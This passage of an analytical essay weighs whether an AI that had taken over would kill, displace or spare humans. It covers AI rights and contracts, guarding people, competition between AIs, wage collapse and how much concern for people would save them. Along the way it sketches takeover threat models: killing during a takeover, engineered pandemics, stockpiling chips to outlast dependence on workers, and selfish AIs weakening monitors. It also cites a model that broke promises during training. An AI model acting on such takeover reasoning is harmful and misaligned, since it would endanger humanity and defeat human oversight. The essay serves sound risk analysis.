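Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But contracts could cover ordinary exchanges, such as computing time in return for a cancer cure, and both sides would gain from each one. If trade were worth an extra 250 a year to each side, peace would be worth more than a successful surprise attack to anyone who expected the trade to last more than eight years. Each side would still do best to attack if it expected the other to, so they would also need some trust.

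Giving AIs rights could make them richer and therefore more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence. A fine would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

The proposal depends on AIs continuing to gain from trade with people, and on courts that can enforce judgments against them. Mohseni warns that any device for holding an AI to its promises must still work if the AI becomes able to outthink the people enforcing it. He expects such devices to work best if people set them up while they can still halt the AI's development. Salib and Goldstein mostly set aside AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking.

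### Why the motive fades as an AI grows stronger

An AI has reason to attack people to prevent interference only if they can interfere. Carl Shulman argues that a superintelligence could guard people to stop them from interfering. He imagines several AI police officers for every human being, which could also run the places where people lived, and estimates that this would take much less than a trillionth of the available resources.

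A rough calculation supports him if the AI has already expanded into space. Ten guards for each of 8.3 billion people, using a kilowatt each, would need 83 TW. That is about one part in 4.6 trillion of the Sun's output and one part in 2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Today, however, 83 TW would be more than four times the world's energy use, and an AI that had only just taken over could not generate that much power. It might manage with far fewer guards by guarding only chip factories and data centres, since people can't build a rival superintelligence without them, but this would be riskier.

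Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than guarding against whatever superintelligence they built next. This may be true, but the difference in effort would become tiny as the AI grew. Paul Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

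The motive should therefore be strongest in AIs of middling power. A weak AI has little reason to start a war it would lose, and a vastly superior AI has little to fear from people. Goldstein says that models of strategic conflict no longer apply to such a superior AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. An AI between these extremes might have a fair chance of winning and still have a lot to lose by waiting.

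A moderately powerful AI would also have cruder ways to take control. Christiano thinks a relatively weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats meant to make governments back down or because it had no other way to be sure that people were harmless. If it won control without killing everyone, its reason for killing the survivors would weaken as guarding them became easier. On this account, the main extinction risk is a weapon, such as an engineered pandemic, that kills far more people than the AI needed to kill to win.

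### When AIs compete with each other

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would matter very little to AIs as a group, but an AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything. It might therefore take the resources people need, or ruin the climate, even if it would prefer that people live.

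Suppose two AIs are competing for a prize worth 1, and each would give up 0.01 to keep people alive. If both hold back enough to spare people, or neither does, they split the prize equally. If only one holds back, it gets 0.4 and its rival gets 0.6. People survive only if both hold back. Including the 0.01 that each AI assigns to human survival, the payoffs to one AI are:

| | Rival spares people | Rival does not |
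|---|---|---|
| **This AI spares people** | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| **This AI does not** | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Each AI does better by not sparing people, whatever its rival does, so people die even though both AIs wanted them to live. Each would have to value people's survival at more than 0.1 for sparing them to be the better choice when its rival also spares them. An AI with no rivals would spare them if it valued their survival at more than the 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ it would lose by leaving them their sunlight. In this example, competition raises the amount of concern needed by a factor of more than 200 million.

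The figure of 0.6 assumes that a small lead matters a lot. If two AIs' industries both double every year, a three-day lead makes one only 0.6 per cent larger than the other. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by roughly a month, which would make a rival's industry 6 per cent larger. If the industries double every week, a three-day lead makes one 35 per cent larger. A lead of a few days therefore matters most if growth is much faster than Binder estimates, or if the AI that strikes first can destroy the other.

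AIs might avoid the problem by agreeing to leave Earth alone. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. But *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that an agent can be intelligent without being good at bargaining. Intelligent agents may have different ideas of fairness or misjudge each other's strength. Commitments can also cause conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a possible "commitment race", in which AIs hurry to bind themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

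Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, whether people survived would depend mostly on what that AI wanted. Christiano's argument depends on several AIs of similar strength still competing once they are powerful enough to make Earth unlivable.

States could put AIs under the same pressure. Rendall and colleagues note that governments may fear that a rival's AI will find their submarines or mobile missile launchers and leave them unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the available countermeasures. But governments might strike first in a crisis even if the fear were mistaken. An AI that its owners built to win a war would have both orders and incentives to put speed ahead of people's safety.

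### Displacement without an attack

Competition between AIs could also push people aside without violence. Mohseni cites Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation would end that reliance.

In Mohseni's model, competition could then favour AIs that give people nothing, because AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose most AI-run firms leave a tenth of their resources to people and a few leave nothing. If monitors catch the selfish firms half the time and take 30 per cent of what they have, those firms lose 15 per cent on average, more than the 10 per cent they save, so they die out. If monitors catch them only 30 per cent of the time, they lose 9 per cent on average and spread.

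The monitors might be AIs from the same population. Selfish AIs would then weaken the monitoring as they spread, and in the example with 50 per cent detection, they would take over once they made up more than a third of the population.

This could take a long time. Suppose there is no monitoring, the selfish firms double in size every year, and the generous ones, which keep nine-tenths as much, grow by 80 per cent a year. The selfish firms would need about 66 years to go from a thousandth of the economy to half of it. People would have time to notice, but they might not have the power to do anything about it.

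Meanwhile, people who relied on wages could become very poor. If Binder's $30,000 robot lasted five years and worked around the clock, it would cost about 70 cents an hour before power and repairs. Someone competing with it for ten hours a day would earn about $7. That might buy enough food at today's prices, but not if AI-run firms were bidding up the price of farmland. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

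Mohseni finds that people would end up worse off than before AI, which is far less severe than extinction. Unlike horses, people own property and can pass laws. Those who owned the AI firms could live well without working, and could support everyone else if they chose to. But this protection would last only as long as people could enforce their ownership and their laws. Mohseni argues that if an AI did the enforcing, people would depend on that AI caring about them.

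## Whether humans would be useful enough to keep

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if their work was worth more to it than the land and energy they used. People often hire others who are worse than they are at every part of a job, and a superintelligence might do the same. This argument relies on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo described in 1817.

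### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose an AI-run machine and a person can each spend an hour growing grain or sewing shirts.

| Output in one hour | Grain | Shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 40 kg | 20 |
| Person | 1 kg | 2 |

The machine is better than the person at both growing grain and sewing shirts. But in the time it takes each of them to sew a shirt, the machine could grow 2 kilograms of grain and the person only half a kilogram. If they trade at one kilogram per shirt, the person can sew two shirts in an hour and get 2 kilograms of grain for them, instead of growing one kilogram. The machine gets two shirts for 2 kilograms, instead of giving up 4 to sew them itself. Any rate between half a kilogram and 2 kilograms per shirt would leave both better off.

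Yudkowsky works through a similar example with hot dogs and buns in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects anyone. The person in the grain example is better off than if they had grown grain on their own, but they could have done that only because they had a field.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses Ricardo's example of England and Portugal. Ricardo assumed that each country could refuse to trade and live on what it made. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still want each country to make what it was relatively best at, but would decide how much the Portuguese kept.

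### A wage that does not buy food

Even people who are free to refuse may not earn enough to live on. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid, as Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI*. If a machine can do an hour of human work for ten cents, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents for it. A person would then earn a dollar for ten hours of work, which does not buy a day's decent food. Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about 70 cents an hour, so a $4,000 robot would cost about ten cents an hour.

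Some economists expect a shortage of computer chips to keep people employed. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* describes the economist Noah Smith's argument for this. If an hour of AI time could earn $100 in drug research, its owner would not rent it out to do an accountant's $30 job, so the accountant would keep the job.

This argument works only while AI time is scarce. As factories made more chips, owners would run out of $100 jobs for their AIs and start using them for the $30 ones, and competition would push the price of AI time down towards the cost of supplying it. Smith himself adds that the argument fails if people have to outbid AIs for things like farmland and electricity, a caveat that a reader quotes in the discussion under Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025).

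Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here *L* is labour, *K* is machines and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is proportional to *A* × *L*^(a−1) × *K*^b × *W*^c. AIs that can do any job count as labour.

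With exponents of a = 0.6 for labour, b = 0.3 for machines and buildings, and c = 0.1 for land, the wage falls to 1,000^(−0.4), or about 6 per cent of its old level, if AIs multiply the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If machines and buildings also multiply by 1,000, the wage falls only to 1,000^(−0.1), or about half its old level. The fixed amount of land causes this remaining drop, and each further thousandfold expansion of labour, machines and buildings would roughly halve the wage again.

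Better technology raises *A*, which could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and he guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. If AIs can replace those workers, labour doesn't become scarce, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI.

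Cheap robots would also make food cheaper, so whether people could feed themselves would depend more on the price of land than on their wage in dollars. Feeding one person takes about 330 square metres at a good wheat yield of eight tonnes a hectare. Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would supply 13 kilowatts on that land, enough to run a dozen or more humanoid robots. That power would be worth about $16 a day at five cents a kilowatt-hour. Land is not scarce enough today for this competing use to matter much, but a long industrial expansion would make it scarce, and people who had only their wages would then go hungry.

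### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual precedent. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who notes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carriages. The internal combustion engine then replaced them in those jobs, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

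The long delay is a reason not to rely on recent experience. The economist Anton Korinek expects something similar for people. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, he argues that automation probably raises wages up to a threshold, after which they suddenly collapse.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, disputes the comparison between human workers and horses. The discussion of his earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, lists several differences. Engines could replace horses completely, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

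These points are reasonable for an economy that people control, where wages are only one source of income, as *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues. But premise 4 concerns a world in which a misaligned AI has already taken over and people don't own the AIs. A superintelligence with good robots would also be a much closer substitute for human labor than today's systems are.

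Horses did not go extinct, however. According to a reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. Soares's explanation is that some people like horses. If so, their survival gives no reason to think that a superintelligent AI would keep humans merely because they were useful.

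### Why people don't trade with ants

Another common reply to the hope that AI would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this reply is wrong about why we don't. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or leave our houses when asked, and people can't get most of this by force.

Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI might affect the world, estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a small cafeteria's floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guesses $5 with a bit extra to attract them. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she estimates that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. So the colony could probably clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human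 cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI could talk to us. Some trades would need only a very simple message, such as "go over there and we won't kill you".

Lermen replies that ants lack concepts as well as language. An ant colony hired as spies could not report whether a country was building submarines, because ants don't know what a submarine is. People might be similarly unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted. Lermen's argument seems too strong, since people can follow instructions without understanding the reasons for them, and Grace's simplest trades need very little understanding.

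Lermen's better reply is that ants could do things for us that we can't do ourselves, because we can't build reliable robots that small, whereas a superintelligence could build machines to do whatever people do. Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but she thinks we might keep various niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

Another reader responds to Lermen with the example of mosquitoes. If we could make a deal with them, we would supply stored blood in return for no more bites, because that would take fewer resources than wiping them out. A weak species can therefore trade its good behaviour as well as its labour. People could offer an AI the same trade, but the AI would give less in return as it became better able to stop them from interfering. The deal with mosquitoes would also use up only some blood, whereas people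 occupy farmland. An AI would have to remove them only once to keep that land from then on.

### Building a better partner

Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023) that a sufficiently capable AI takes you apart once it "can rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". He thinks we keep cows partly because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into something more useful to us. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may collapse.

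The argument is that an AI would have reason to replace human workers if the replacements were worth their cost. It doesn't depend on the AI wanting the atoms in human bodies, which it could get elsewhere. If growing a worker's food takes up land that could supply $16 of power a day, a $30,000 robot that did the same work would pay for itself in just over five years. Human bodies are quite efficient, running on about 100 watts, but people sleep, get tired and have to eat crops, which capture only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on them. Barnett argues that an AI running on hardware no more efficient than a human body would still produce more for the same energy.

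Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the best economic case that humans would be useful enough to keep. The AI in Thompson's model gives human welfare no weight and can take whatever it likes, but it would still leave people some of what they produce, as a sensible autocrat does. Suppose people produce 100 units of goods a year if the AI leaves them 40, and nothing after the first year if it takes everything. Taking everything yields 100 units once, while taking 60 a year yields 120 by the end of the second year. The AI does better by taking 60 a year as long as it values next year's goods at more than 40 per cent of this year's. If it is too impatient, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that has no patience and that people can't punish or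 escape.

This model's weakness is its assumption that the AI can get the goods only from people. If machines on the same land could produce 1,000 units a year, the AI would give up 1,000 to collect 60 by leaving people there. A patient AI would have more reason to clear the land than an impatient one, because the machines would take time to make up for the resources used to build them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a similar example, in which an AI could make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. The AI would be better off buying the person's video than going without it, but better off still taking the energy and making its own.

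Thompson's argument is therefore good for as long as people can produce things that machines can't, or can produce them more cheaply.

### An AI that still needs people

AI currently depends on people to keep it running. Yudkowsky has described a takeover in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts replies that this would destroy the AI too. Power stations need operators and spare parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Only a few companies can do each step, and engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads, having learned it on the job.

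According to AI Impacts, good robots would not be enough to replace human workers, because most people have hands that could do these jobs but very few have the skills. An AI would need to practise to be sure that it could do everything, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or force the necessary workers to keep working until it had learned their skills, but there are a great many of them, spread across many countries.

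The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, but an AI without them would also have less reason to kill everyone.

One reader objected that an AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. The reader thought AI Impacts had overlooked some fairly obvious ways around the difficulties, such as stockpiling. An AI that could run on a twentieth of the world's AI chips could keep the rest as spares, which would last it a century or more if they survived storage. It would then need only enough robots to maintain a few sites, not enough to run the whole chip industry.

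An AI might not need to practise running factories, power stations and chip plants in secret, because companies are already trying to automate them to save money. The companies would test the machines, fix the faults and announce the results. They might spend years helping an AI become able to do without people.

An AI's dependence on human workers mainly affects the order of events. An AI with long-term plans has a strong reason not to kill everyone until it has robots that can replace them. It could still take over before then and leave people working in the power stations, in which case humanity would be disempowered but not extinct for as long as the work lasted.

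### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots are still far from replacing those workers. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model for controlling robots. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany as part of a pilot project. Its only task was to take metal brackets out of bins and place them on trays in the order each car needed, which it did with a 96 per cent success rate.

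A DeepMind director said that closing the remaining 4 per cent would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. The gap matters because errors accumulate. A 50-step repair with an independent 96 per cent chance of success at each step, and no retries, would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time.

General-purpose language models can also control robots now, though less well. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could walk the robot through a warehouse without knocking packages over. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.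 They struggled most with grasping things.

Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. An attempt typically took 16.6 minutes and cost $164 in AI processing. With the same model and better control software, it succeeded every time, took four minutes and cost about $13. A person paid $30 an hour could do it in ten seconds for about eight cents, so human labour was still some 150 times cheaper, but better software alone had cut the AI's cost to about a thirteenth.

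Robots also cope badly with surprises. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost any surface but not on one particularly rough carpet. Robots still learn many of their skills from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. The same roboticist had designed a set of everyday challenges, such as spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock, that were meant to be too hard for current methods, but robots completed them within months.

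## Whether a little concern for humans would save them

Once an AI has machines that can do everything people do, it no longer needs people, and premise 4 then depends on whether it has some other reason to keep them alive. Most people in this debate agree that a takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether an AI that had seized power and cared only very slightly about people would let them live.

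### What sparing people would cost

Christiano made the case for survival in the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, because industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and he guessed that keeping Earth livable would set the AI back by about a month.

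Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what a civilisation could otherwise have reached, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. A month therefore loses one part in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is well inside Christiano's range. The loss would be larger if aliens were expanding towards us, because they would take some of the territory first. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, allows for this and puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year. That is at most 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a month, or just under a billionth.

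An AI would give up much less by leaving Earth its sunlight than by losing time. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that stayed in the Solar System would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap in its solar collectors. An AI that could reach other galaxies would have about 10²¹ other stars, so its loss would be practically nothing.

An AI could also spare people without sparing the planet. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), preserving Earth would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while industry ruined the planet would cost less than that. Keeping them only as uploads, digital copies of their minds running on computers, might cost a trillionth or less. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on 100 watts, so about 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone, roughly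 a twentieth of the world's present energy use. (Making the food would take more.)

As before, the AI spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. Here *w* is the share of its attainable resources it would give up to keep them alive (*h* in the earlier table), and *c* is the share it would have to give up to do so. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that helping strangers they mostly don't care about or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

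### How likely a tiny preference is

Christiano thinks an AI may well care slightly about what humans want, because people, the only highly intelligent minds we know, care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thinks humanity would give up much more than a millionth of its resources for such creatures. An AI could be a million times less generous and still give up a trillionth of its resources.

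Training is unlikely to remove such a preference, because one that uses only a trillionth of an AI's resources makes no measurable difference to performance. Training also seems to produce an untidy collection of preferences. If an AI had 1,000 of them, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of favouring living people, the chance that at least one did would be about 86 per cent.

Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to argue that an AI would never have enough, because at least one of its many messy preferences would probably be open-ended. Anyone who accepts this argument but rejects the similar one about kindness needs to explain why. The obvious reason is that a huge variety of preferences are open-ended, while preferences that protect living people may be very rare, but nobody knows how rare they are.

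Yudkowsky expects them to be rare because he thinks human kindness came from many accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, couldn't tell exactly who was related to whom, usually lived near their allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Aliens might lack some of these influences, and he expects an AI to lack nearly all of them.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, other minds will probably have their own features that make them kinder. When many independent influences add up, an extreme total is less likely, so humans are less likely to be an outlier. Language models have some obvious influences toward kindness, since they learn by imitating human writing and training rewards them for treating people well.

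Christiano does find one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. People became kind while they were still fairly stupid, and evolution had little time to act on them after they became clever. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so if kindness kept lowering its score, training would eventually remove the kindness. Christiano doubts that kindness often lowers the score. The o3 experiment gives some reason to worry, because the model became much more willing to break a promise during training that rewarded finishing tasks. But breaking a promise to a supervisor is much less extreme than not caring whether humanity exists.

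### A billionaire and $77

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. When he wrote it, Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77.18 is of that fortune. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give you $77.18 if you ask, even though he would never miss it.

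Yudkowsky intended this as an answer only to the claim that the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but says that whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it. He adds that if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would still be very unlikely to buy any particular thing, because the money would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases and there are far more possible things to buy than that.

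An AI would not choose at random what to preserve, though. In 2019 Arnault's family and LVMH pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, more than two million times the sum in Yudkowsky's example, because the cathedral mattered to them. Humans would be conspicuous to an AI because they built it, wrote most of what it learned from, and were an obstacle it had to get past to take over. Christiano could accept everything Yudkowsky says about Arnault and still think people have a reasonable chance of being among the things an AI would use resources to preserve.

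### Caring about the right thing

Soares claims in *But why would the AI kill us* that making an AI care a tiny bit about humans, in a way that would last as it grew more capable and reflected on its values, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". On this view, the hard part of alignment is making an AI care about actual people in a way they would welcome, and strengthening that concern would be comparatively easy.

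Christiano replies that AI could come to care about humans without anyone intending it, just as kindness evolved in people without anyone aiming for it. He is right that something can be hard to build deliberately and still often arise by accident. But if only a narrow range of motivations would count as concern for humans, such concern is also unlikely to arise by accident, so the dispute is about how narrow that range is.

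Yudkowsky and Soares think only a very narrow range of AI preferences would be good for humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they warn against treating alignment as a single scale, because an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. As an extreme example, they imagine a superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeated the same "best" day forever.

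They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. They list ways this could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. The last column of the table covers whether every human would die.

| What the AI does | What happens to people | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Yes |
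| Separates people and gives each a limited supply of wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Not at first |
| Satisfies every desire, including spite and vengeance | They live in a cruel world | No |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s forever | They can't act on anything they learn later | No |
| Lets people change, but steers them towards its own tastes | They slowly become something they would have rejected | Unclear |
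| Counts nearly all animals equally | It builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Possibly |
| Copies everyone's brain into a computer and leaves the copies alone | The first to master the system become permanent dictators | Depends on whether a copy counts |

Only the first outcome clearly kills everyone, so the list is much better evidence that slight concern would not give people a good future than that it would not keep them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, but they think even the terrarium is unlikely.

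One reason they give is that preferences distort one another. People who love nature might still want to wipe out mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetics to animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. Similarly, Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

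So an AI can choose a better use of the same resources over keeping people alive, even when *w* is greater than *c*. Suppose it values living people at 10⁻⁹ of its resources and an improved version of people at 3 × 10⁻⁹, and each would take 10⁻¹¹ of its resources. An AI that wanted both would keep both, because it values each at more than the resources required. It would get rid of living people only if it saw the improved version as their replacement.

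Christiano thinks Soares exaggerates how hard it is to help someone in a way they like. If people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, he argues, they would notice that it didn't want to be murdered and would try something else, without needing a complete theory of its preferences. Soares answers that a creature can agree to every step of a process and still end up with an outcome it would have rejected at the start. He expects people to ruin themselves if they get power before wisdom, as many teenagers would.

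Soares said this exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but says that if it built an optimised copy of humanity and discarded the original, he would count that as killing us. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as survival.

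Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, expects that a superintelligence would stop being kind to existing creatures once it reflected on why it should be. It might see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones it could create. Habryka suspects that he would reach the same conclusion if he thought for long enough. Christiano replies that this is a prediction about human nature, and he doesn't believe that people with plenty of time to think would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. If Habryka is right, people would have reason to fear wise and powerful humans as well as AI.

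Shulman thinks the distinction between death and disempowerment matters for what to tell the public, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. He compares overstating the danger to a climate campaigner saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that the futures he expects would involve something most people would call death.

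### When an AI cares and people die anyway

An AI can have the right kind of preference for people to live and still let them die. Redwood Research thinks AIs are more likely than not to have at least a small motivation to spare people, but it describes several situations in which this would not be enough.

The estimated loss from a month's delay, based on Ord's figure, assumes that the AI minds only the galaxies it loses by waiting. If it also values later results less than earlier ones, the loss rises very quickly.

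| How much less the AI values results a year later | Cost of a month's delay (*c*) |
|---|---|
| No less | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.001% less | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% less | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% less | 9 × 10⁻³ |

An AI that discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, a low rate by human standards, would need about 50 million times as much concern for people to spare them as a perfectly patient AI would. It might avoid much of the delay from sparing them by moving them into shelters, but it would still have to build the shelters. Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over, particularly if the takeover took a long time, and would be more willing to make a deal with humans instead. An impatient AI would therefore be less likely to take over, but a takeover by one would be deadlier.

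Competition can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, two AIs both wanted people to live, but competition raised the value they had to place on human survival to a tenth of the value of the prize before they would spare people.

The condition *w* > *c* also makes an unstated assumption about how an AI's concern for humans changes as it gains resources. Some AIs might set aside a fixed share of whatever they have, as a person might give 1 per cent of their income to charity. Others might put a fixed value on human lives, which would matter less and less relative to their other aims as their resources grew.

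A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI of the second kind, which loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would give up 8.3 million stars to save 8.3 billion people. But Matolcsi estimates, based on Ord's work, that a year's delay in expanding into space loses three galaxies, or about 300 billion stars. So to save everyone, the AI would accept a delay of only about 15 minutes. To accept a month, it would have to value each person at about three stars. It would still leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, so the danger to people would come almost entirely from the first rush to industrialise.

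When Redwood Research says that small motivations may be enough to save humans, it means the first kind of concern. People often behave this way, and few would kill a planet's inhabitants to gain a galaxy, even if they thought they could do a lot of good with it. But an AI that simply added up value across the universe would behave in the second way, and training on tasks with numerical scores might favour such an AI.

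An AI might also never act on a tiny preference. A billionth of a person's waking life is less than two seconds, and few people deliberately set aside two seconds in a lifetime for a particular goal. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never carry out extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. A superintelligence could do many more things at once, so it would have less reason to neglect such a priority. But it would need to act on this one from the beginning, when it was busiest, because everyone might be dead if it waited a century.

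An AI that wanted humans to exist but didn't care which ones could keep a few alive and let everyone else die, which would prevent extinction only in the strict sense. Ten thousand people using 10 kilowatts each would need 100 megawatts, the output of one small power station. The AI could also save human DNA and make new people later, which would satisfy its preference without saving anyone now alive.

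### Payment from aliens

Even an AI that didn't care about people might spare them if someone else offered it something in return. In the simplest case, if the AI expects to meet alien civilisations as it spreads through space, and some of them would like humans to exist, it could sell humans to them.

This need not take many resources. The frozen brains of everyone alive would weigh about 12 million tonnes, one part in 500 trillion of Earth's mass, and digital scans might weigh far less. So storing people could be worthwhile for the AI even if it thought a sale unlikely.

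Soares accepts that this is plausible. But he objects that humanity wouldn't be trading with the AI, since people would have lost everything and would be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers. He adds that an alien might buy several copies of the same person, run them a billion years later, or alter their minds before waking them, which he thinks most people would call death.

Storing scans of people takes fewer resources than keeping them alive, so the AI would have reason to keep people alive only if buyers would offer more for that. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, so the AI might have to preserve the scans or people for tens of millions of years before making a sale. A living population would be much harder to keep unchanged for that long than a store of scans. The buyers would also have to care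 about humans in particular. One reader of Redwood Research's notes says that kind aliens might be just as pleased to see a trillion happy beings of some other kind.

### Agents who never meet

Some people think an AI could cooperate with beings it will never contact. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and a distant civilisation wants weak species everywhere to survive. Sparing people would leave the AI with 1 fewer paperclip, but the civilisation is willing to make 3 where it lives if it predicts that the AI will spare them. They can't exchange messages, so each has to work out how the other thinks. If the AI believes that being the sort of AI that spares people raises the probability of getting those 3 paperclips by more than 1/3, it expects more paperclips if it spares people. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side causes the other to act.

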